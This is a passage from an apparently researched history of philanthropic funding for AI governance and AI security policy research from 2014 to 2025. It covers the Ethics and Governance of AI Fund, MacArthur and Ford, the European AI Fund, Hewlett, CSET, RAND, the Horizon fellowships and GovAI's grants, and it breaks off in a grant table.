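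### The first $7.6 million

The fund announced its first awards on 10 July 2017. According to Omidyar Network (2017), $5.9 million of the $7.6 million went to Harvard and MIT. The other $1.7 million went to seven smaller recipients:

- AI Now, a research group in New York, studied bias, data collection and health care.
- Data & Society, also in New York, studied the human labour hidden inside supposedly automatic systems.
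- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brought lawyers and engineers together on how to make an AI system's workings interpretable.
- Access Now, a digital-rights group, worked on guidelines for the European Union's new data protection law.
- FAT ML held a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.
- Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong ran workshops and case studies on AI in Asia.
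- ITS Rio studied how AI was developing in Brazil and the rest of Latin America, and co-hosted a symposium on inclusion.

The anchors began with media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, as the fund and its research programme came to be known, described them as among the "most impactful, near-term arenas" for the technology. A TechCrunch article that the Media Lab reposted, *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, gives a reason for each. Algorithms such as Facebook's news feed influenced what people read. Biased data could appear objective when used in investigations and court decisions. Self-driving cars might improve mobility for nearly everyone, but companies or governments could abuse them. The three subjects match the events of 2016 so closely that the news probably influenced the choice as much as any survey of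 the field.

John Bracken, a vice-president at Knight, told TechCrunch that the donors looked for projects that would build networks across fields and complement the anchors' work. Results from every grant were due within twelve months, a much shorter horizon than Open Philanthropy's. The short timeline suited systems that courts and companies were already using.

### How the fund spent the rest

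By the time it closed, the fund had given $23,325,884 to 39 grantees for 42 projects. Etulain and her colleagues, who do not list Pallotta among the donors, count $26 million raised. Staff, administration and the evaluation presumably took up some of the difference. The founders had expected others to join, but the total never grew.

Harvard received $8.3 million over three years and MIT $6.2 million over two, together 62 percent of all the money awarded. Another $8.1 million went to 29 "network grants" averaging about $280,000. Tim Hwang, the fund's director, and the two anchor institutions found these recipients among people they knew. They wanted to decide quickly and without an overly formal process, which the evaluation calls a "Silicon Valley mindset". This approach risked favouritism, and the funded projects include Hwang's own 2021 online conference on disinformation.

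The AI and the News Open Challenge was the one competition open to outsiders. It drew more than 500 applications (Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*), and seven winners shared $750,000 (Berkman Klein Center, *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*, 2019). About one applicant in 70 won, compared with one in eight in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Even small grants could change what a group was able to do. The founders of Tattle, an Indian project that archives rumours from messaging apps for fact-checkers, left their jobs to work on it full time once they had a $100,000 grant.

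The fund also gave money to people it did not usually support. It gave $250,000 to GovAI, which depended mostly on catastrophic-risk funders, for surveys of what AI experts and the public thought about governance.

In August 2021, as the money was running out, the Miami Foundation and the donors hired Caribou Digital, a research firm, to find out what the funding had achieved. The last project finished in 2022.

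### A test for bias at Amazon

One of the fund's clearest results came from the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000 for a research programme on governing new technologies. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell compared European discrimination law with the statistical tests that computer scientists use to detect bias. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a difference matters, so no program can settle whether a decision was lawful. The three researchers proposed that organisations at least calculate one standard measure, which judges and regulators could use as a starting point.

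The measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among similar cases. Suppose a company has two departments with 100 applicants each. The first has 20 female applicants and hires half of all who apply. The second has 80 female applicants and hires a tenth. If each department hires men and women at the same rate, women make up 59 percent of everyone the company rejects and only 30 percent of those it hires. Within each department, women's share of the rejected equals their share of the hired, so the disparity averaged across departments is zero. If one department had rejected women at a higher rate than men, the average would have been above zero. Someone must still ask why so many women apply where there are few openings, and whether department is a fair basis for comparison.

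Amazon built the researchers' ideas into SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking machine-learning systems for bias, and publicly credited the paper. Etulain and colleagues report that all customers of Amazon's cloud service can now run the tests, that other companies can use them too, and that the bank HSBC adopted insights from the research. The legal argument is now part of a tool that engineers already use, but customers don't have to act on the results.

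### MacArthur, Ford and Open Society

The MacArthur Foundation had begun earlier, giving Data & Society $400,000 in 2014 to study "intelligent systems", meaning software that exercises judgement in place of human managers, in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* says the project aimed to find principles that held across these fields and develop specific legal recommendations. The grant came a year before the Future of Life Institute's competition and was about the size of a large project grant from that competition.

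From 2016, the MacArthur Foundation mostly gave general support. Its *New York University* lists a $1.5 million grant in 2017, lasting a little over four years, for AI Now, which the university housed. AI Now was to do empirical research and policy analysis on bias, labour, basic rights and critical infrastructure. MacArthur also gave $15,000 in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019 for workshops on how to challenge automated decisions in court.

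Ford's early AI grants were more specific. The Ford Foundation's *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate* records $250,000 in 2017 for a single post to guide research on how AI affects civil rights. Its *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program* records another $250,000 in 2019. Ford then gave Data & Society general support grants, the second of which was partly for its research on labour.

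| Recipient | Funder | Awarded | Total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | MacArthur | 2017 | $1,500,000 | General support |
| AI Now | Ethics and Governance fund | From 2017 | $662,000 | Research on bias and public accountability |
| AI Now | Ford | 2017, 2019 | $500,000 | Civil rights post and policy research |
| Data & Society | MacArthur | 2014–2020 | $2,300,000 | Intelligent systems, then general support |
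| Data & Society | Ford | 2019, 2021 | $1,400,000 | General support and labour research |
| Data & Society | Ethics and Governance fund | 2017 | $200,000 | Human labour in AI systems |
| Partnership on AI | MacArthur | 2017–2022 | $2,550,000 | General operations |

These grants total $9.1 million. The table leaves out MacArthur's awards of $41,000 or less, mostly for events and papers, and an $875,000 grant to Data & Society for work on privacy in education. About 80 percent of the total was general support or close to it, far above the median share among American foundations. AI Now and Data & Society could therefore take up a new problem without first asking a funder.

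Omidyar's money reached both groups through the joint fund, and Etulain and colleagues credit its $10 million to Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded. The Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros, belonged to NetGain, a partnership with Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Mozilla on the public's interest in the internet, a subject much wider than AI. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Seek a More Web-Savvy Nonprofit World* (2016), the partners gave more than $18 million in NetGain's first year. Members made most of these grants separately, and only five grants of $250,000 were joint.

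Ford's totals also cannot provide a reliable figure for AI governance research. Its technology and society programme had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees in January 2021, according to the Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society* (2021), but the programme also covered broadband access, net neutrality and free speech.

### Why fund harms that people can already see?

Ford began its case for these grants by pointing out that social media companies had allowed discriminatory advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and that biased algorithms had sent more police into communities of colour. Researchers can measure such harms, find the people affected and check whether a change in the law helped. This removes some of the uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm, which had held Open Philanthropy back. Few people doubt that reducing unfair loan refusals would be good,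 though a particular remedy may still have drawbacks. A ban on police use of face recognition, for example, protects people from surveillance but might leave some crimes unsolved.

MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, its strategy as of June 2022, also called for research that "centers the expertise of historically marginalized communities", on the idea that people affected by a system notice failures that its designers miss. One of the joint fund's small grants offers some support for this idea. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking outlet, used $75,000 to investigate AI in areas such as disability, work and justice. Technology companies then contacted its journalists to say they had not known of the harm their systems did. However, living with a system's decisions does not show a person how the system works, so the argument favours joint research over either group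 working alone.

Foundations also saw civil society as a check on companies and the state. Companies profit from the systems they sell, and governments buy them to police people or decide who gets benefits, so neither can be relied on to look for faults. Ford wanted independent groups with enough technical knowledge to spot harms early and negotiate with both. It said that a coalition of civil rights advocates and technologists it supported had helped bring about Google's ban on targeted advertising for predatory payday loans and several city and state bans on facial recognition. Ford was assessing its own grantees, however, and many others campaigned for the same changes.

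MacArthur's support for the Partnership on AI fits this reasoning less well. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership, and MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* describes its appeal as common ground for organisations that might otherwise have no reason to work together. Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 because it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. MacArthur gave the Partnership $800,000 that year and $750,000 in 2022. Access Now's experience suggests that talking there put little pressure on companies, though there is a case for keeping a place where they and their critics can talk.

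The joint fund's spending also fit poorly with the idea that affected communities are experts. Universities received 80 percent of its money and advocacy groups 5 percent. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. MacArthur gave its grants by invitation only, so a community group unknown to its programme officers could not apply.

### The European AI Fund

In 2019 several European foundations met at Mozilla's office in Berlin. According to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*, they wanted civil society, and "not just big tech companies", to have a real say in policy. They launched the European AI Fund in September 2020. The seven founding members were the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. The Ford Foundation joined within about a year.

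The timing mattered because the European Union was preparing its AI legislation. Philea (2020), a network of European foundations, reported that the fund's first open call offered €1 million to groups that already worked on AI and automated decisions. The fund also sought organisations that had never worked on AI but whose members felt its effects. It gave €1.55 million to 16 organisations, an average of just under €100,000 each. The King Baudouin Foundation lists groups representing patients, sex workers and undocumented migrants among the recipients, alongside established digital-rights campaigners.

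Most of this funding supported AI governance practice. The open call was for policy and advocacy work, and a second, invitation-only round dealt with technology and Covid-19. The founders wanted groups able to monitor AI's effects and hold its users to account, which takes some research, but few recipients were research institutes. The European AI Fund's strategy report, *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021), used a list of ten functions that a healthy field would need, starting with policy expertise.

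Money remained tight. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), published under the fund's later name, described foundations stretched by the war in Ukraine, climate change and inflation, and a "fight" to get AI on their agendas. The fund's total awards have since reached €13.6 million across 27 countries, with money from 20 funders, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

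### What the evaluators found

Caribou Digital read more than 200 documents from the American fund and conducted 30 interviews, 25 of them with grantees. About a third of the grantees could show that they had informed governments or companies, and ten of the 39 linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Most of this evidence came from the grantees themselves, and only eight of the 37 organisations surveyed replied. But confidentiality agreements prevented some grantees from discussing their influence on companies, so the count may also miss some successes.

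Advocacy groups had some of the most concrete results. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts used part of a $500,000 grant to hire a lawyer for its campaign against face surveillance, and contributed to eight local bans. In New York, the Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in a long campaign for a law that makes the police publish how they use each surveillance technology. Research could also lead to policy. AI Now developed algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines the likely effects of an automated system, and Canada's government proposed to require them for all its systems. These examples don't prove that advocacy was a better use of money than research, because bans are easier to count than slow changes in how officials think, but they do suggest that 5 percent was a low share for advocacy.

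Grantees produced more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Seven grantees, who received 6 percent of the money, reported no effect beyond their papers or prototypes.

The fund also began without an explicit theory of change, and the evaluators had to reconstruct one from its documents. This is surprising because Hewlett, one of the fund's donors, has a method that starts with such a plan. However, Hewlett had given only $1 million, and Martin Tisné of Luminate recalled that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all". A detailed plan might have been out of date within a year, but the donors could have agreed at the start on what to measure.

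### Too small and too scattered?

TechCrunch remarked in 2017 that a few million dollars might look like "a drop in the bucket" beside the technology companies it usually covered. Open Philanthropy's 2019 award to Georgetown was more than twice as large as everything the joint fund gave away. Critics could also object that the fund's projects ranged from war algorithms to heart disease to art exhibitions. The evaluators found no official effort to bring the projects together, and one respondent called the broader field "a morass". The two anchor institutions did not sustain their collaboration.

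Some of those involved replied that the variety was deliberate. They described the grants as bets, or experiments, to learn whether journalism, lawsuits, technical tools or public education would do most to make AI fairer. This approach is close to hits-based giving, and a few of the bets succeeded. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, had raised $25 million by the end of its $750,000 seed grant. The FAT ML conference received $166,714 and grew from a small workshop into a leading venue for research on fairness. But the donors didn't arrange for anyone to compare the results, as experiments require, until most of the money had gone.

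The fund's spending was more concentrated than the complaint about scatter suggests. Two anchor universities, among the richest in the country, received almost two-thirds of the money, which is partly why the other grants were small. If the two had received half instead, the fund could have made about ten more network grants of average size or increased the existing ones by a third.

The evaluators conceded that donors could never match what companies and governments spend on AI. They saw the fund as a counterweight that could support work industry had no reason to pay for. That is a fair defence of grants like the one to the Oxford Internet Institute, where a modest sum led to a tool that a very large company adopted. It is less convincing for training researchers or monitoring an entire industry, which need steady funding for many years.

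MacArthur's staff later described slow progress. When the foundation adopted its first strategy for the field in 2020, the people doing this work did not see themselves as part of a field. Sears and Castleberry, who run its technology programme, now see an "emerging, if fragile, ecosystem" and have narrowed their grantmaking to the evaluation, auditing and accountability of AI systems. MacArthur and Ford have also joined Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to the Partnership on AI.

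## Grants that joined AI governance to national security, 2014 to 2025

In 2017 the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million to the joint ethics fund, much less than it was spending on computer security. Its Cyber Initiative, which ran from 2014 to 2023, funded university centres and think tanks, some of which later began working on AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded a new security think tank focused mainly on AI. By 2025 donors had also paid for AI research at RAND and for staff in congressional offices and federal agencies.

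### Hewlett builds a field and leaves it

In *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) asked Hewlett's board for $4 million a year for five years. The money had been supporting a nuclear security programme that was coming to an end. They had found a lot of spending on cybersecurity but very little thinking about policy. The Department of Defense reportedly planned to spend $23 billion between 2014 and 2019, yet many officials told them that few if any resources were going into a framework to guide such spending. Think tanks received little money for the subject, and it came mainly from companies, which skewed their work towards how government action affects industry. One interviewee compared the field to nuclear security before Thomas Schelling and others developed a general theory of deterrence.

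Garcia and colleagues proposed to fund independent research and bring together experts from government, industry and universities. They believed more trust and better debate would produce a field able to solve problems that none of these groups could handle alone. They hoped to see the beginnings of a network, early signs of a shared framework, more funders and better information within five years. These goals were much looser than the numerical targets Hewlett had set for its education programme.

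The Hewlett Foundation soon expanded the plan. Its board had another sum available, gave $5 million of it to the Ebola response in Africa, and invited Berkeley, MIT and Stanford to submit proposals for the rest, without an open contest like the one the Leverhulme Trust was about to hold. In November 2014 each university received $15 million for a centre on cyber policy. This brought the foundation's commitment to $65 million, which it described as the largest by a private donor to the field.

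The university centres were meant to train people who understood both technology and policy, and think tanks were meant to employ them on current problems. In 2014, Hewlett gave more than $2.2 million to think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. After renewing the initiative in 2017, Hewlett made larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer think tanks, including Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019.

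Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) puts the initiative's ten-year total at $163.6 million, including $157 million in 344 grants. Most of this money did not fund AI governance research. Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly enough to include encryption, surveillance and net neutrality, and its main grants for AI work at CSET totaled only $5 million.

Hewlett had always intended the initiative to be temporary. Informing Change, the consulting firm it hired for the final evaluation, found that many interviewees expected the university programmes to last, but it was unclear whether the think tanks had enough money to continue. Some interviewees thought Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other foundations, which may have concluded that their help wasn't needed. If they were right, Hewlett made one of its original goals harder to reach and might have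 done better to recruit partners at the start.

The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* calls the programme "indispensable" to the field and concludes that the grants both created and benefited from the wave of interest in cyber policy. That seems fair. The attacks on Sony Pictures and the Democratic National Committee would have drawn attention to the subject anyway, but the grants paid for three university centres.

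### A think tank built around Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy recommended the five-year, $55 million grant that launched CSET, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The grant was $10 million more than Hewlett had given its three university centres combined.

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept progressing quickly, people would demand government action more often. A major funding decision or a new regulation could then greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy thought well-advised officials were more likely to get such decisions right.

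The case also depended heavily on the centre's founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policy and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. He had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into producing meat without raising animals. Open Philanthropy thought his combination of qualities was unique.

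Matheny's colleagues came from similar backgrounds. William Hannas had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's centre for open sources. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst who later joined OpenAI's board, had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI for Dafoe's group at Oxford.

CSET joined Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* cites the university's "extensive networks in security policy" as an advantage. CSET planned to write short, practical analyses for officials, brief them in person and prepare its own staff and students for government jobs. This work is easier to do a few miles from those officials than in Oxford or California.

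Open Philanthropy worried that the grant might be premature, because so little was known about advanced AI that good advice might be impossible. It also worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. It said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

### Chips, workers and China

Much of CSET's early work was about what a country needs to develop AI and who has it. Advanced AI systems require specialised computer chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. Saif Khan studied this supply chain for CSET. In a 2020 paper with Carrick Flynn, who had helped Dafoe set up his group, he argued that the United States and its allies should coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Muehlhauser's 2020 list of helpful work included Khan's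 research from that year.

Another team studied the people who build AI systems. Its leader, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that the team wanted to know how to get more of the scientists, engineers and product managers the United States needed "to lead in A.I.", including inside government. A third subject was China's own science and technology, which suited Hannas's experience. CSET's stated goals included assessing developments in countries that interested American policymakers.

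Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Murdick took over CSET. Open Philanthropy added $42 million that year, bringing its total to $97 million, and CSET's funding from all donors for 2019 to 2025 passed $100 million. By then the centre had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had all cited its research, and former staff worked at the National Security Council and in Congress. Murdick attributed these results to funding that let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

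Other donors gave far less, often for particular projects. Hewlett funded CyberAI, which CSET launched in January 2020 to study how AI may change cybersecurity and how secure AI systems are. A $3 million renewal brought Hewlett's support for it to $5 million over five years. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave CSET $250,000 for the same project and $500,000 the following year. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 to CSET in October 2024, after the Cyber Initiative had closed. That was about a quarter of Hewlett's average annual support for CyberAI. The evaluators' doubts about how think tanks would manage without Hewlett look reasonable, although CSET had a much larger donor.

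CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of more than $10 million. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among those that gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia gave smaller amounts. CSET says that its own researchers and questions from policymakers determine what it studies, and that it does not advocate for policies. Its publications may still assess which actions would promote security, and such an assessment can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

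### Gifts to RAND

In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a think tank that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy made the first of a series of gifts to RAND the next year, and Matheny decided which programmes would receive the money.

| Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school and China centre |
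| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund |
| July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school and China centre |
| **Total** | **$32,000,000** | |

With the first gift, Matheny launched the training programme and the research fund. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the largest gift, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a smaller gift for the two original programmes.

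Open Philanthropy gave a further $5 million that July. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million a month later, all of it for the centre of that name. In 2025 Matheny divided a gift among the same four uses as in October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The $32 million excludes a separate $14 million from Open Philanthropy that Matheny assigned to biosecurity.

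In all, Open Philanthropy committed $87 million to AI and related security work at two institutions while Matheny led them. These commitments are a very large example of Karnofsky's advice to trust particular people. Matheny, however, was already a senior official when Open Philanthropy backed him, much like the experts Carnegie had funded before the Nunn-Lugar Act.

A discretionary gift lets the head of a large institution start a programme quickly and change it as events require, but it gives outsiders little information with which to hold anyone accountable. The term "research fund", for example, could cover almost any question about technology and security, and the public descriptions of these gifts do not list the studies the money paid for.

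### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon fellowships grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Zwetsloot helped recruit staff there in 2019 and met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy specialist and teach them the basics of AI. He found few training programmes for the technical candidates, so he designed one.

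Zwetsloot had no experience running a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project at first. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award for the first group to January 2022. The $2,869,940 was for the fellows, their hosts and other costs. Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Three went to federal agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office, and two to the Senate, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and the other with a subcommittee on space and science. Some fellows worked on biosecurity rather than AI.

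Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes a next round in which fellows bound for agencies and think tanks would train part-time for ten weeks, usually while keeping their existing jobs, and then have two months to find a host willing to accept them. Fellows bound for Congress would train full-time for three weeks. Placements lasted six or twelve months, and many could be renewed. Most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, plus money for health care. A congressional office could therefore gain someone who understood machine learning without paying a salary. Zwetsloot did not want to match technology companies' pay, because that might attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

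The programme became independent as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which spent $2.66 million in its first year. It received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023 for general support, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings.

It is hard to work out how much of the $30.1 million came from Open Philanthropy's donors. Good Ventures alone accounts for 39 percent. Another $6.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds the donor-advised fund that Open Philanthropy normally used. If that money also came from Open Philanthropy's donors, their share rises to about 61 percent. The National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable supplied a further $10.9 million. They also manage accounts for many donors, and the filings don't show who recommended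 the grants.

Horizon takes no position on policy, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowships to influence specific policies. But Open Philanthropy favoured applicants who shared its own priorities when it chose fellows for the original programme. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, the organisers said they were "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of AI and a few other technologies. A funder can influence which risks a Senate office hears about by selecting people who already worry about them, which is partly why the programme became the subject of a press dispute in 2023.

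### Eric Schmidt's commission, project and fellowships

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny served. The commission was a public body, so its work was not philanthropy. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

The commission closed that October, and Schmidt used his own money to continue its work. He founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, ran it. They modelled it on the Special Studies Project, in which the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid Henry Kissinger and others in the 1950s to study the challenges facing the United States.

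Schmidt's fellowships for researchers had broader aims. In February 2022 he and his wife, Wendy, committed $125 million over five years to AI2050. The programme asks researchers to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050, and to work on a problem that had to be solved for that to happen. Fellows have worked on the reliability of AI systems, uses of AI in science and AI's effects on society. So only part of the $125 million supports AI governance research, and an even smaller part concerns national security.

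Schmidt gave little to CSET by comparison. The centre lists Schmidt Sciences, the couple's research philanthropy, among donors who gave between $15,000 and $199,999. His main contribution to security research was an organisation of his own, whose explicit purpose was American competitiveness.

### Does security research encourage a race?

Open Philanthropy funded security research less for competitiveness than because it thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and what it called emergent effects, which arise from how rivals react to one another. Examples of emergent effects include an arms race and a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a government attacks because it fears losing the ability to do so if it waits. Defence and foreign-policy officials will make many of the decisions that raise or lower these risks, and a funder that avoids these officials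 leaves others to advise them.

Under Muehlhauser's definition, AI could be transformative without coming close to human intelligence. He gave the example of American and Russian systems that automate key parts of nuclear command and cause a large war by mistake, though he hoped this was very unlikely.

The objection is that research on who leads in AI may encourage the rivalry that makes such accidents more likely. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. Some of CSET's research was open to this criticism. Zwetsloot's team asked how the United States could lead, and Khan and Flynn asked how to keep China dependent. The Washington Examiner observed in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices,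 secured influence* that national-security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour export controls to limit China's military use of AI. An official could support the controls while ignoring the altruists' concerns about accidents.

In its case for funding CSET, Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 essay by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that security officials often concentrate too much on technological superiority. A technological lead does not prevent accidents or a dangerous response from a rival, and Open Philanthropy thought the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse. It chose CSET partly because it expected Matheny's team to make officials more aware of them.

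Open Philanthropy funded a 2019 paper, also on Muehlhauser's list, in which Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania of CSET examined how great powers might cooperate on AI safety and security. It also recommended $365,361 for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation to study hypothetical scenarios in which AI affects strategic stability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*.

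The answer is convincing about Open Philanthropy's motives but less so about the effects of its grants. Officials can use research on which chipmaking machines China cannot build for itself either to negotiate or to compete. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Khan and Flynn had recommended controls on the equipment two years earlier, though many others had also pressed for action. The restrictions may slow the military use of AI in China and give American developers more time to make their systems safe. They may also make China less willing to cooperate and push it to build its own chip industry. Open Philanthropy had often declined to pursue intermediate goals because of uncertainty like this, but it could not expect a think tank with its own research agenda to do the same.

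## How the Centre for the Governance of AI was funded, 2016 to 2026

CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has also relied mostly on Open Philanthropy, but it had a much slower start. It grew out of a research group that Dafoe set up at Yale in 2016, and for the next eight years other organisations received funding on its behalf. By 2025 it was an independent nonprofit spending $11.9 million a year.

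### Grants in other institutions' names

Dafoe led the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale and started the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017. GovAI succeeded both in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. None of the three was a separate legal entity, so donors paid the universities. Open Philanthropy's grants for Dafoe's research went to Yale in 2017 and to Oxford in 2018. The Oxford programme, an offshoot of the research centre that Musk's money had helped to start, also received part of Open Philanthropy's large 2018 award to the institute. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund paid for some of GovAI's surveys.

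Anyone who adds up GovAI's funding from grant databases will miss most of this money. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI begins in 2020, with the $450,000 that went through BERI. It leaves out the $729,090 for Dafoe's research at Yale and Oxford and an unknown part of the institute's award.

### Why GovAI left Oxford

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's account, the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. This was a serious problem for GovAI, whose main funder was willing to pay for more researchers. Paying for visitors through BERI helped a little, but GovAI could not keep growing that way for long.

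GovAI had to decide on its future in 2021, when DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his position there. GovAI then announced that it would become a nonprofit. Its leaders had already considered this because they expected a nonprofit to have much lower administrative overheads and more freedom to start new activities. By then, most of GovAI's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The freeze probably made leaving more attractive, but Dafoe's new job determined the timing.

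GovAI's departure was well timed. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI had about 20 staff at the start of 2024 and spent $6.07 million that year, about as much as the institute received from its main early donors between 2005 and 2016.

GovAI was not yet legally independent when it left the university. Its fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures, the charity that housed that centre and several similar projects. GovAI ran its own affairs, but the trustees of Effective Ventures had final authority over it. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI separated from its sponsor in 2024 by setting up an American charity, which controls a British nonprofit company, and turning its advisory board into a board of directors with formal powers.

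### What independence changed

GovAI could now hire when it had the money. In 2023 it hired a specialist to run recruitment. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) credits this with making hiring rounds substantially more efficient, but does not say how long the rounds took. Full-time staff grew to 30 by the end of 2024 and 40 by the end of 2025, including people in one-year visiting posts.

The Centre's accounts do not show whether it pays researchers better than Oxford did. They combine salaries with taxes, visa costs and payments to short-term fellows, so dividing staff costs by the number of staff would give a misleading average salary.

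It is also hard to check whether overheads fell as hoped. In 2023 GovAI spent $1.1 million on overheads, 28 percent of its $3.9 million total. When it left Effective Ventures the next year, it had to take over the work its sponsor had done, and its operations team more than doubled. Later reports include the operations team's pay in staff costs, which account for about 60 percent of spending, so the overhead figures are not comparable. In 2025 GovAI spent $2.4 million, about a fifth of its budget, on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. Administration was expensive, but GovAI controlled it and could expand it as the organisation grew.

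### The grants, 2020 to 2025

According to the EA Forum's entry on the centre, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools money from many donors. Open Philanthropy provided about 80 percent of the combined total. The table lists the dated awards and two small ones that fall between December 2021 and May 2023 in Open Philanthropy's list.

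| Date | Funder | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $450,000 | General support |
| December 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 | Field-building, over two years |
| 2021–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power |
| 2021–2023 | Open Philanthropy | $19,200 | Research assistant |
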